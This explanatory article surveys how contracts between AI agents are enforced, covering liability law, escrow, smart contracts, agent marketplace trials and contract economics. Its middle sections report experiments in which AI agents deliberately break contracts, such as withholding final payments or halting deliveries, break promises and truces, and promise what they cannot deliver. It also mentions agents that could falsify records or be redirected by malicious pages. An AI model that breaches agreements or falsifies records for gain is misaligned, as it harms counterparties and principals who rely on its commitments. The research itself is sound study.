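# Who enforces contracts between AI agents, and how enforcement fails

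## What AI agents agree to with each other, and what enforcing it involves

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as negotiating, booking or paying without a person approving each one. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents now buy and sell for their principals, and sometimes both parties to a deal use one. The two agents exchange offers, often in ordinary language, until they agree on terms. Whether either party has to keep to those terms depends on an enforcer, which is whoever or whatever makes a party perform or penalises it for not performing.

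Most of the vocabulary comes from contract law. A promise is one party's statement of what it will do. A contract ties promises together, so that each side performs in return for the other's performance. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which models cooperation as an exchange of promises, likewise treats a contract as an agreement made up of many promises in both directions. Lawyers reserve the word "contract" for agreements that a court would enforce. Writers on AI agents also use it for agreements that only a program or a marketplace enforces. A breach is a failure to do what the contract requires. A remedy is what the injured party gets for a breach, usually money but sometimes an order that the other side perform.

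*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that instructions, policies and the terms of a deal are all text, and text cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, or a malicious web page may redirect it. It may also favour its supplier over the client who hired it, for instance by choosing the supplier's products when it shops, and the client may have no way to inspect how it chose. Training makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents break agreements that nobody enforces, but a low average rate doesn't assure a buyer with a single order at stake that the agent will honour that order.

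### The agent promises, the principal owes

When an office manager orders paper, the employer owes the money. An AI agent can likewise commit its principal, the person or company it acts for, but it cannot owe anything itself. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), humans can own property, enter contracts and answer for what they do, while machine agents have no inherent legal status and cannot enter a binding agreement unless a legal entity sponsors them. Putting the obligation on the agent by statute would not help much because, as Ciliberto and colleagues observe, a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care about breaching it. The other side can therefore collect only on the principal's obligation.

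The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a template statute that the United Nations commission on trade law published for states to adopt. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed its formation. The parties may agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was. Without one, the action counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome surprised that person. The law gives only narrow protection against surprises. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, one party cannot rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the other could not reasonably have expected that action.

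Banks' terms assign responsibility similarly. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, in a version that took effect in August 2024, treats any request made with the customer's credentials as authorised, regardless of who is using the website. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bank began telling customers in its online user agreement that they are responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf.

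*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that the ordinary law of agency makes a principal liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and that few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. An instruction like "go make $1 million" leaves the limits of that authority very unclear. Hadfield and Koh consider two solutions. Lawmakers could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered under the name of a person or firm that answers for everything the agent does. Or they could grant agents legal personhood, as they did for corporations, so that an injured party could sue the agent itself. Personhood would be useless unless the agent also had assets that a court could seize to pay a judgment. Both solutions need a reliable way to identify an agent, and Hadfield and Koh found in 2025 that the infrastructure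 for this was missing.

### Four jobs

Any enforcer must keep a reliable record of the terms, decide whether the parties met them, compel performance or payment, and excuse or adjust obligations when circumstances change.

A worked example from Ciliberto and colleagues contains all four. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agency's fee, a separate 300 euros, is held in escrow. The agency gets it once the bookings are confirmed and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the fee back.

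Enforcement starts with a record, because every later step depends on it. If the family's copy of the contract has a limit of 2,000 euros and the agency's copy has 2,500, nobody can tell whether a booking for 2,300 broke the contract. So both parties sign the same text, and the system that runs the contract logs each action. Future partners also need records of how an agent behaved in earlier deals, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify these records unless someone builds a system that prevents it.

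Some terms are easy to check, such as how much was spent. Others, such as whether a hotel is good enough, require judgement. The parties in the example agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and accept as final the rating that the model gives a hotel from photos and reviews. This settles the dispute even if the rating is wrong, so a family that arrives at a dismal hotel the model rated 8 has no complaint under the contract.

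The 300-euro deposit enforces the agreement. The money has already left the family's account, so the family cannot refuse to pay once the trip is arranged, and the agency cannot collect it before then. A court usually does the reverse, deciding who owes what before pursuing the money. But a 300-euro deposit does little for a family whose passport has gone to a fraudster. To prevent harms that compensation cannot undo, Ciliberto and colleagues propose a system that runs an action only after the agent has supplied a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with the terms.

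The example contract provides least for adjustment. If the consulate refuses the visa through no fault of the agency, the family gets its refund and the agency has worked for nothing, but the agency accepted that rule. If a strike closes the consulate and the visa arrives on day 31, the contract still requires a refund, although both sides might have preferred to wait a day. No contract covers every such event, and an enforcer with no power to adjust the terms will apply the written rule to cases that nobody had in mind.

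Existing protocols do only part of this work. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), which proposes a contract protocol for agents, notes that they move tasks and money between agents but have no mechanism that ties a task to its payment and to proof of completion.

### Two deals that agents have made

The best-documented agreements between agents come from a week-long office flea market in which AI agents did all the trading for 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the market in *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style. The answers became the standing instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings in Slack, a workplace chat program, haggled in ordinary language, and closed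 deals without checking back with the people they represented.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real, and participants completed a survey before learning which one it was. In that version, the agents struck 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The participants then met and exchanged the actual goods, and Anthropic paid each of them with a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

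Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. An enforcer would not have helped the people who got worse terms, because a poor price is not a breach and people don't complain about losses they haven't noticed.

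Another participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. Under the UNCITRAL rules, the buyer would probably have to pay because the seller had no obvious reason to know that the purchase was unexpected.

Project Deal was a very easy test of enforcement because the parties were colleagues, the sums were small, and Anthropic controlled the money and had promised that the exchanges would go ahead. Anthropic concludes that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". This is a little too strong, since UNCITRAL had adopted its Model Law in July 2024, but a model law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

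The second case is a single deal with a more elaborate legal setup. On June 18, 2026, two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract for a logo. ClawBank sets up companies, bank accounts and digital wallets for agents, and Shodai turns agreements into software that tracks and executes them. According to the companies' account, reported by the crypto news outlet Unchained in *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract*, the agents agreed on the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, with one milestone. They signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the signed document to a program on a blockchain. A trade article, *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, adds that both agents were incorporated in Ohio and that the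 program pays automatically when the milestone is accepted.

A Ricardian contract is a signed document that people can read as prose and from which a computer can extract the key values. Grigg's *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About* traces the form to work on financial instruments in 1995. The claim that this was the first Ricardian contract between agents comes from the companies themselves. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) had already defined an agent-to-agent contract as a binding agreement, recorded on a blockchain, that executes automatically and is legally enforceable.

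The main difference from Project Deal is that the agent operates through an incorporated company, which can hold money, sign documents and be sued. It is unclear how well the deal tests this arrangement, because both agents were ClawBank's, and its founder, Justice Conder, had given them their goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". Neither had an evident reason to cheat the other. The deal shows that such agents can get from negotiation to payment when all goes well, but not what would happen if the buyer rejected the logo and the seller objected. The trade article raises other questions, such as whose testimony a court would take, and whether an agent whose model has been upgraded since signing is still the same counterparty.

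### Tools and candidates

Four technical terms recur in proposals for enforcing such deals.

A blockchain is a ledger kept in matching copies on many computers, which add to it under shared rules. No single operator can change an old entry unnoticed, which makes a blockchain attractive for recording terms and payments.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. Despite the name, it need not be a legal contract, and UNCITRAL notes that such programs can run with no connection to any contract.

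An oracle is a source that supplies a smart contract with facts about the outside world, such as a price or the arrival of a parcel. The program has no other way to get these facts, so a wrong report can cause a wrong payment.

Escrow is money or property that a third party holds until agreed conditions are met. It spares each side the risk of performing first and getting nothing in return.

Agreements between AI agents have four possible enforcers. Courts interpret the agreement after a dispute arises and can order the losing principal to pay. In escrow with arbitration, a neutral party holds the money and a chosen decision-maker decides who gets it. Smart contracts are code that transfers assets automatically when set conditions are met. Platform operators, which run the marketplaces, payment networks and accounts that agents use, can reverse a payment or exclude a party that misbehaves.

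Real arrangements combine different kinds of enforcers. In February 2026 an AI agent on a social network for AI agents asked what happens when one agent pays another for a service and the other never delivers. Its own answer, which *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces, combined escrow in a smart contract with arbitrators who put up their own collateral. The European Law Institute, a more conventional body, also combines enforcers. Its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* are meant for use in either a framework contract between two firms or a marketplace's terms and conditions, so a platform could apply the same rules that a court would later interpret.

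One enforcer can also obstruct another. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Bank of America was limiting agents' access to customers' deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises. A principal may then owe money under a valid contract that its agent cannot pay. The logo deal had at least three possible enforcers: a court that could hold the Ohio companies liable, the smart contract that released the payment, and ClawBank, the platform operator that supplied the accounts. If the smart contract had paid for a logo that a court later found defective, the court could have ordered the seller's company to return the money, but collecting it would have depended on what that company still owned.

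## Whether AI agents keep agreements that nobody enforces

Enforcement matters less if agents keep their agreements without it. The most detailed test of whether they do is ContractSim, a simulation introduced in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). Two players negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over eleven simulated weeks, with no court, escrow or marketplace to enforce it.

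### The catering game

In the main version, a customer with $200 buys pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer cooks and delivers in the five even-numbered ones. The customer's payoff is the money it has left plus the value it places on the dishes it received. The caterer's payoff is what it was paid minus what it spent on ingredients.

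The caterer works with mozzarella, basil and tomato. In the hardest settings, the price of each ingredient jumps between two levels, and up to two units of each spoil between rounds. The caterer may also pay for six units and receive as few as three. The customer sees only the dishes that arrive. Six settings combine three levels of uncertainty with a poorer or richer caterer and a customer who values the dishes less or more.

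To measure good conduct, Sajja and colleagues treat a contract as a limit on how the two sides may behave. A pair of strategies complies if it satisfies the terms with at least 95% probability, which leaves some room for bad luck. They wrote three programs. The complier earns as much as it can within that limit. The exploiter ignores the limit and, in this game, does nothing, because a caterer whose customer pays regardless only loses money by buying tomatoes. The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, then stops paying or delivering.

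The conditional complier is both the standard of comparison and the main test partner. It cooperates by default and protects itself against a cheat, so an agent that breaks a contract with it cannot justify the breach as self-defence. The value of a contract is what each side could expect to earn if both played as conditional compliers.

### What the agents agreed to

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each setting, with up to 50 rounds per negotiation. They reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations. Of those deals, 84.9% left both sides better off than no deal, and the rest left at least one side worse off.

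The bad deals came mostly from the uncertain settings. With little or no randomness, all nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, but only three did when uncertainty was high and the caterer started with just $20. Even there, a simple bargaining program that opens with a high demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches found mutually beneficial deals without access to the other side's private information.

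A contract can include contingency clauses, which might let a caterer whose basil doesn't arrive substitute another dish, deliver the shortfall later or accept a smaller payment. The agents rarely wrote such clauses on their own. When their prompt included a line warning of default and suggesting these clauses, they wrote more of them, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil.

Caterers also offered things they could not deliver. Their proposals were feasible only 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at least 96% for customers' proposals. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an agent's setup prevents it from keeping a promise. For example, an agent might promise to check on an order next week when nothing will be running it by then. The threat of a penalty cannot make such an agent perform, but it might make principals more careful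 about what they let the agent promise.

### How often they broke the contract

For the performance stage, Sajja and colleagues replaced the negotiated deals with 180 contracts they had generated, and told each agent that it had negotiated its contract. This kept bad bargaining from affecting the results, but it also meant that no agent had actually agreed to the contract it was asked to perform. Every model played both roles in every contract against each of the three programs. Including control games between programs, there were 4,860 games.

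The table shows the share of games against the conditional complier in which each player broke the contract first. It also shows the share of the models' classified breaches that were deliberate.

| Player | Broke the contract as customer | Deliberate | Broke the contract as caterer | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
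| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | – | 2.8% | – |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90% of its contracts, even though it met its obligations in 83% of its turns before any breach by the caterer. Its typical breach was withholding the final payment. A customer that makes the first five of six payments and skips the last breaks its contract but meets its obligations in 83% of its turns.

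Suppose the contract calls for six payments of $30. A customer that skips the payment in week 5 saves $30 but loses three deliveries, because the conditional complier stops cooking. The last delivery arrives in week 10 and the last payment is due in week 11, so skipping that payment saves $30 when there are no deliveries left to withhold. Sol earned about $22 more than the conditional complier earned as customer.

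Caterers spend money before they deliver, which gave them a different temptation. One Opus 5 caterer delivered as promised until it judged that the ingredients would cost more than the remaining payments were worth. It then stopped on purpose and forfeited those payments.

The agents were much harder on partners who cheated them. Against the exploiter, they breached in return in 89.5% to 100% of games. Some were slow to retaliate. As a caterer, Opus 5 lost almost $20 on average, its entire starting capital in half the settings, before it gave up on a customer who never paid.

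### Hard contracts are not the explanation

The difficulty of the contracts does not seem to explain the breaches. Sajja and colleagues tested this by varying the probability that a competent caterer could fulfil the contract, from 55% to 95%, and by adding clauses that excused or softened a shortfall. Agents broke the easier contracts about as often as the harder ones.

Customers give the clearest evidence, because they only have to pay. The conditional complier's results also support this conclusion, since as a caterer it failed on only 2.8% of the same 180 contracts.

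Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning at the moment of each first breach and sorted the breaches by type. Averaged over the three models, 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' were deliberate, so contract difficulty doesn't explain the overall pattern. Among caterers, Opus 5's breaches were nearly always deliberate, while about two thirds of Gemini's were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash while trying to comply. These shares are rough, since one model labelled everything in a single pass and 63 of Sol's breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

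### What one more instruction does

All of these agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Sajja and colleagues reran the games with additions to the prompt. In one addition, they told the agent to avoid being the first to violate the contract and to plan ahead so it wouldn't have to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that a violation might cost it future contracts with the same partner. Breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The second addition represented reputation, an institutional incentive, but only through text in the prompt.

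Complying with contracts reduced payoffs for both customers and caterers. Customers' payoffs fell towards what the conditional complier earned, since much of their advantage had been money they owed. Caterers ended up well below the conditional complier, a program that kept nearly all its contracts and still made $49 on average. Honesty alone therefore can't explain the caterers' loss. Apparently they also spent more than they needed to when honouring a contract.

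An effect this large is useful to a principal who wants an honest agent. It offers less reassurance to the other party, which cannot see the prompt, because the principal may profit from leaving the sentence out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will need institutional incentives, because otherwise principals may encourage their agents to breach.

Instructions seem to matter less for bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to the office flea market in which agents traded books on employees' behalf, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Similarly, most additions to ContractSim's negotiation prompt had no significant effect.

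Agents were also sensitive to changes that should not have mattered. Sajja and colleagues relabelled one of the highly uncertain settings, a catering trade, as hotel cleaning, with all sums multiplied by 100, and as AI hosting, with all sums multiplied by 1,000. The game stayed the same. Across both roles and all three partners, Opus 5 breached first in 32% of catering games, 44% of hotel games and 57% of hosting games. The trade and the sums changed together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

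### Whether the setup produced the breaches

An agent that withholds a payment after being told to maximise its payoff is arguably following orders. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that such an agent might behave no better without that instruction. The study used two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but didn't change its value to anyone else. The buyer held an option to purchase the product at $15,000. Every seller adapted the product when the buyer's only alternative was no sale, but none did when the buyer could let the option lapse and name a new price.

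The sellers had judged the buyers correctly. When Yao and colleagues told buyers that the seller had already paid for the adaptation, the buyers offered at most $1,000 for a product worth $22,000. Deleting the instruction to maximise profit changed none of the sellers' investment choices, and the buyers' offers stayed near zero. The deletion was incomplete, because one of the two versions of the rules still described the payoffs as profit. The contract allowed the buyers to let the option lapse, so they broke no promise. Still, the experiment shows that agents can pursue their own side's payoff quite ruthlessly without being told to.

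ContractSim also banned renegotiation, so a caterer facing a ruinous week could not ask for an extra week or a higher price. If it could, some of the deliberate breaches might have become agreed amendments. But when Yao's buyers were free to set a new price, they used that freedom against the party that had already spent its money. People in an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz were more trusting, and sellers invested in 67% of pairs under the same kind of renegotiable option.

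Other experiments confirm that agents break promises, though their percentages measure different things. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had publicly announced they would do in a game, then let them choose in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. This is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers had assigned the announcements, nobody had given anything in return, and many of the departures hurt nobody. Models departed 38% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense, and 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group. The prompts again told the models to maximise their payout.

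Whether an agent keeps a promise also depends on how much the promise restricts it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played a board game of shifting alliances in which betrayal is a normal tactic. They broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They more often kept promises to defend or stay neutral, which restricted them less.

A model's conduct in one kind of deal is a poor guide to its conduct in another. The testing company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms (Vending Times, 2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model two and Kimi one. In ContractSim, Opus 5 had been the best customer and GPT-5.6 Sol by far the worst. However, the truces were agreements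 to coordinate prices, so breaking them could benefit shoppers, and a low breach rate is desirable only if the agreements deserve to be kept.

ContractSim also assigned each agent a single partner. In an open market, an agent has to find its own. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, found that models differ in how well they handle noisy search results and resist manipulation, and that these differences grew as the market became more complex. A principal can therefore lose money because its agent chooses a bad partner, as well as through breach.

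ContractSim had no enforcer, so it cannot show how much one would help. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, ran a game with and without an enforcer. Two copies of the same model cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step, and neither starts with chips of the other's colour. Each can promise to use its own chips for the other's later steps. Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. In some cases, the player had run out of chips and could not keep the promise.

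The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. A program carried out the contract by moving the promised chip at the promised square, and a player that could not supply the chip scored zero. The pair's combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time, up from 61% without a contract. On boards where only one of them needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68% and the stronger player's did not change significantly.

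Only some forms of enforcement helped. Wyse and colleagues tested keeping the agreement in ordinary language and having a judge model decide at each step whether it applied. On the boards where the players needed each other, both finished 46% of the time, less often than with no contract. The players had secured about as many squares as under the programmed contract, but they more often treated the agreement as sufficient and stopped making the extra trades they needed to reach the goal.

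## Why no contract covers every case, and what renegotiation does

The programmed contracts that helped Wyse's players worked on a small board, where the players could see every possible move in advance. Parties to a commercial deal can rarely foresee everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably didn't mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Economists call such a contract incomplete because it does not state what should happen in every possible situation. A contingency is an event, like the hurricane, that changes what the parties would want the contract to require.

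When a contingency arises, the parties can renegotiate, which means changing the terms by agreement. The prospect of renegotiation can keep them from making a good deal in the first place, even though nobody has to accept a worse deal when renegotiating.

### Why terms are missing

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) sets out the three reasons economists usually give for why no contract covers every case. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or be unable to describe it in advance. Writing a term for it may cost too much. Or the enforcer may be unable to establish whether the event happened, even if both parties know that it did. Economists call such a fact unverifiable. For example, a supplier and its customer may both know that the supplier cut corners, although neither could prove it to a judge.

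Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to settle a matter later, when they expect to know more, or to let a court settle it. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a party may also avoid mentioning a risk because doing so would reveal information. For example, a supplier that asks what happens if its factory closes could make the customer wonder whether a closure is likely.

### Hold-up

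Suppose A hires B to supply a data feed worth 100 to A. B first has to spend 60 on work that is useless to anyone else, such as converting its records to A's private format. Delivery then costs B nothing in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth it costs 150, perhaps because one of B's sources has shut down, so the parties should cancel. If they do, the deal is worth 90 on average before subtracting the 60 B spent on preparation, and 30 after.

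Now suppose that either side can reopen the price once B has done the preparation. B cannot recover the 60, so the two bargain over the 100 that the feed is worth. If they split it evenly, B gets 50 in each of the nine good cases and nothing in the tenth, or 45 on average. B can foresee this and won't spend 60 to earn 45, so it never builds the feed, and the parties lose a deal worth 30.

This is hold-up, which means using a partner's sunk investment to extract better terms in renegotiation. Expecting it can be enough to stop B from investing, even if A never intends to do it. In Yao's experiment, AI sellers expected it and refused to adapt a product for a buyer who could name a new price afterwards.

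The problem depends on how weak B's bargaining position is. B would invest if it could bargain for more than two thirds of the 100. It would also invest if another customer would pay more than about 33 for the same feed, because B could then fall back on that offer. Hold-up was therefore a minor danger in Anthropic's office market, where sellers could offer their used goods to any other colleague. Hold-up matters more when an agent orders custom work or asks a supplier to reserve capacity.

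### Who decides what the contract leaves open

If a contract has no term for a situation, somebody still has to decide what to do. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, describe a publisher that hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants a second print run, which the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide what the contract leaves open a "residual right of control", and they treat owning an asset as having that right.

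In their model, two firms sign a contract, and each manager then makes an investment that no contract can specify. Later the firms learn what production decisions they face. Bargaining costs nothing at that point and both managers have the same information, so the firms always reach the efficient decision, and the second print run goes ahead if it is worth doing. Ownership affects who gains from it. A printer that owns the press can refuse the job and so charge more for it. Managers anticipate this when they decide how much to invest, and the loss comes from their investing too little.

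Giving one side control takes it from the other, so any allocation can discourage somebody. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another only if gaining control raises its own managers' productivity more than losing control lowers the productivity of the other firm's managers. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart compares residual control to any other good, which is sometimes best held by one owner and sometimes more useful when several share it. Hart developed the theory further with John Moore, and one result of their 1990 work is that assets productive only when used together should have the same owner.

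For AI agents, the equivalents of the printing press are servers, accounts, login credentials and data. Three weeks into the data-feed contract, A may need the feed in a new file format that the contract doesn't mention. If the feed runs on B's server, B can refuse or charge for the change. If a marketplace hosts it, the marketplace may be able to block the change even if A and B both want it.

A right to decide is also of little use to someone who cannot exercise it in time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the capacity to make it in practice. A principal may have formal authority to overrule its agent, but if the agent accepts B's charge for the new format within a second, the agent has real authority over that choice.

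### Whether a contract can be written in payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, question whether unforeseen events justify this theory. B refuses to invest because it expects to earn 45. To calculate that, B must know the odds and the sums involved, but it need not know that a closed data source will cause the trouble. Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who know this much can write their contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Tirole (1999) finds the same tension in the wider literature, where economists assume that people are rational but also that contracting costs keep them from writing good contracts.

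In their simplest illustration, a seller and a buyer know that one good will be worth v to the buyer, but they don't yet know which one. They agree that the seller will name a good later, and the buyer can then accept it and pay v, or reject it and pay nothing. The seller earns money only by naming the right good, so the contract works without listing the possibilities. An upfront payment can divide the gains between them.

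Writing a contract is harder when the good's value depends on how much a party invested and no outsider can verify that value. The contract must then give the parties a reason to report the value honestly. In Maskin's version, the buyer states how much it values the good, the seller states how much the good costs to produce, and each may challenge the other's statement.

Suppose the feed is worth 100 to A, but A reports 70 in the hope of a lower price. B challenges the report. A must pay B a fine and then either buy the feed at 85 or go without it. A buyer who valued the feed at 70 would go without, but A gains 15 by buying, so its choice shows that it lied. If A had told the truth, B could not have made an offer that proved otherwise. The challenge would have failed, and B would have owed a penalty of twice the fine. A can therefore expect a challenge only if it lies.

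Once both reports are honest, the contract can set the price at p = v + c + k, where v is the value to the buyer, c is the seller's production cost and k is a constant agreed in advance. A seller that has invested e ends up with p − c − e = v + k − e. It receives all the extra value its investment creates, so it invests the right amount. Similarly, a buyer that helps lower the seller's cost keeps the whole saving.

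Maskin and Tirole prove that, under fairly general conditions, parties who can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs do as well as parties who can describe every event in advance. Both sides can still end up worse off than under a fully detailed contract if the enforcer can't verify what happened.

It also fails for facts that affect nobody's payoff. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widget comes out blue after hard work and red after shirking, while its quality depends partly on luck. The customer doesn't care about the colour. If the parties had foreseen the colours, they could have agreed on payment for a blue widget, and the worker would have borne no risk from bad luck. If they hadn't, asking about payoffs afterwards would not reveal the colour. An AI agent's activity log may be a similar case. The log can show whether the agent ran the checks it promised, but the buyer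 cares only about the result, so the parties should name the log as evidence when they make the contract.

### How renegotiation breaks the mechanism

The simple contract fails if the buyer can reject the good and then offer less for it. The buyers in Yao's experiment could do almost exactly this.

Renegotiation also breaks the more elaborate mechanism, because A and B can renegotiate the penalty for a failed challenge. B cannot pay that penalty to A, because an A that had lied could then decline the offer at 85, make B's valid challenge fail and collect the money. The penalty therefore has to go to an outsider. But just before B hands it over, A and B would both prefer to split it between themselves. If A can expect a large enough share, it again profits from making a valid challenge fail, so the mechanism no longer keeps its report honest.

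In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. According to Maskin's description of this model and a similar one by Segal, mechanisms like Maskin and Tirole's leave the parties no better off than they would be with no contract if there are enough possible situations and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate.

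The main dispute is therefore whether parties can make that commitment. Hart and Moore's 1988 model, like several later ones, assumes that they cannot, because a court hears about a contract only when somebody sues, and nobody will sue if both parties have agreed to tear it up. Maskin and Tirole answer that the parties could register the contract publicly and carry it out before an arbitrator. They could also agree that whoever reveals a second contract collects a large penalty from the other, which would make any secret deal dangerous to sign. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge Hart's objection that the parties might get around this by trading through a middleman, so that they never sign a second contract with each other.

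Maskin and Tirole also offer a solution that permits renegotiation, in which a gamble replaces the fixed penalty. In Maskin's version, a party whose challenge fails either pays the other a large sum or receives the same sum, with equal probability. The average payment is zero, so the other party gains nothing by making a valid challenge fail, but a party that dislikes risk will still avoid making false challenges. The gamble must be settled before anyone can renegotiate it, and Maskin suggests a computer that would produce the result as soon as a party pressed a key.

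This solution doesn't suit AI agents well. It needs parties that dislike risk and can pay very large sums. A company set up to hold one agent's small balance can't pay that much, and a firm whose agents make thousands of small trades may hardly care about one gamble. The solution also requires the parties to forecast payoffs, and caterers in ContractSim often misjudged even what they could deliver. Maskin concedes that such forecasting may be too much to expect of people, and suggests that limited rationality might explain incomplete contracts better than indescribable events do.

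### What it costs to stop renegotiation

An enforcer that prevents A from reopening the price makes it worthwhile for B to invest. But if it also prevents every other change, B has to deliver in the tenth case, when delivery costs 150 and is worth only 100.

Suppose delivery always goes ahead at the agreed price. B's average costs are 60 for preparation and 15 for delivery, so it needs a price of at least 75. A will pay up to 100. Any price in between works, and the surplus is 25. That is 5 less than the ideal, because one time in ten the parties waste 50.

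An ideal judge, who cancels delivery and payment in the tenth case and otherwise holds both sides to the contract, would raise the surplus to 30. The parties could also reach 30 without a judge if the enforcer required delivery unless both agreed to cancel. If the price is 80, B would lose 70 by delivering in the tenth case and A would gain 20. Cancelling saves them 50 in total, and if they split that saving evenly, B pays A 45 to be released.

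| Arrangement | What happens in the tenth case | Prices both sides would accept | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side can reopen the price | B has not invested, so there is no feed | none that would hold | 0 |
| Delivery is always forced | B delivers at a loss | 75 to 100 | 25 |
| Delivery is forced unless both agree to cancel | B pays A for its release | 72.50 to 102.50 | 30 |
| An ideal judge cancels delivery | neither side owes anything | 66.67 to 100 | 30 |

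Renegotiation ruins the deal in the first arrangement but improves it in the third, because the outcome depends on what each side has if the talks fail. In the first, B has spent 60 and has no buyer. In the third, the original contract still stands, so A cannot use B's sunk investment to lower the price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from Hart's work the general point that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one. A useful enforcer would therefore hold each party to the contract unless both agree to change it. Real systems differ in whether they allow such changes.

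A judge is worth having only if disputes are cheap enough. Suppose delivery in the tenth case costs c and a dispute costs d. Forced delivery yields 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (100 − c) − 60, or 40 − 0.1c. Going to the judge only in the tenth case yields 30 − 0.1d, which is higher only if d is less than c − 100. If c is 150, a dispute must cost less than 50, which is half the feed's value.

Forced delivery becomes less valuable as the cost of delivering in the bad case rises. Once delivery costs 400 in the tenth case, forced delivery leaves the parties no better off than if they had made no deal. A judge would still be worth using at that point if a dispute cost less than 300.

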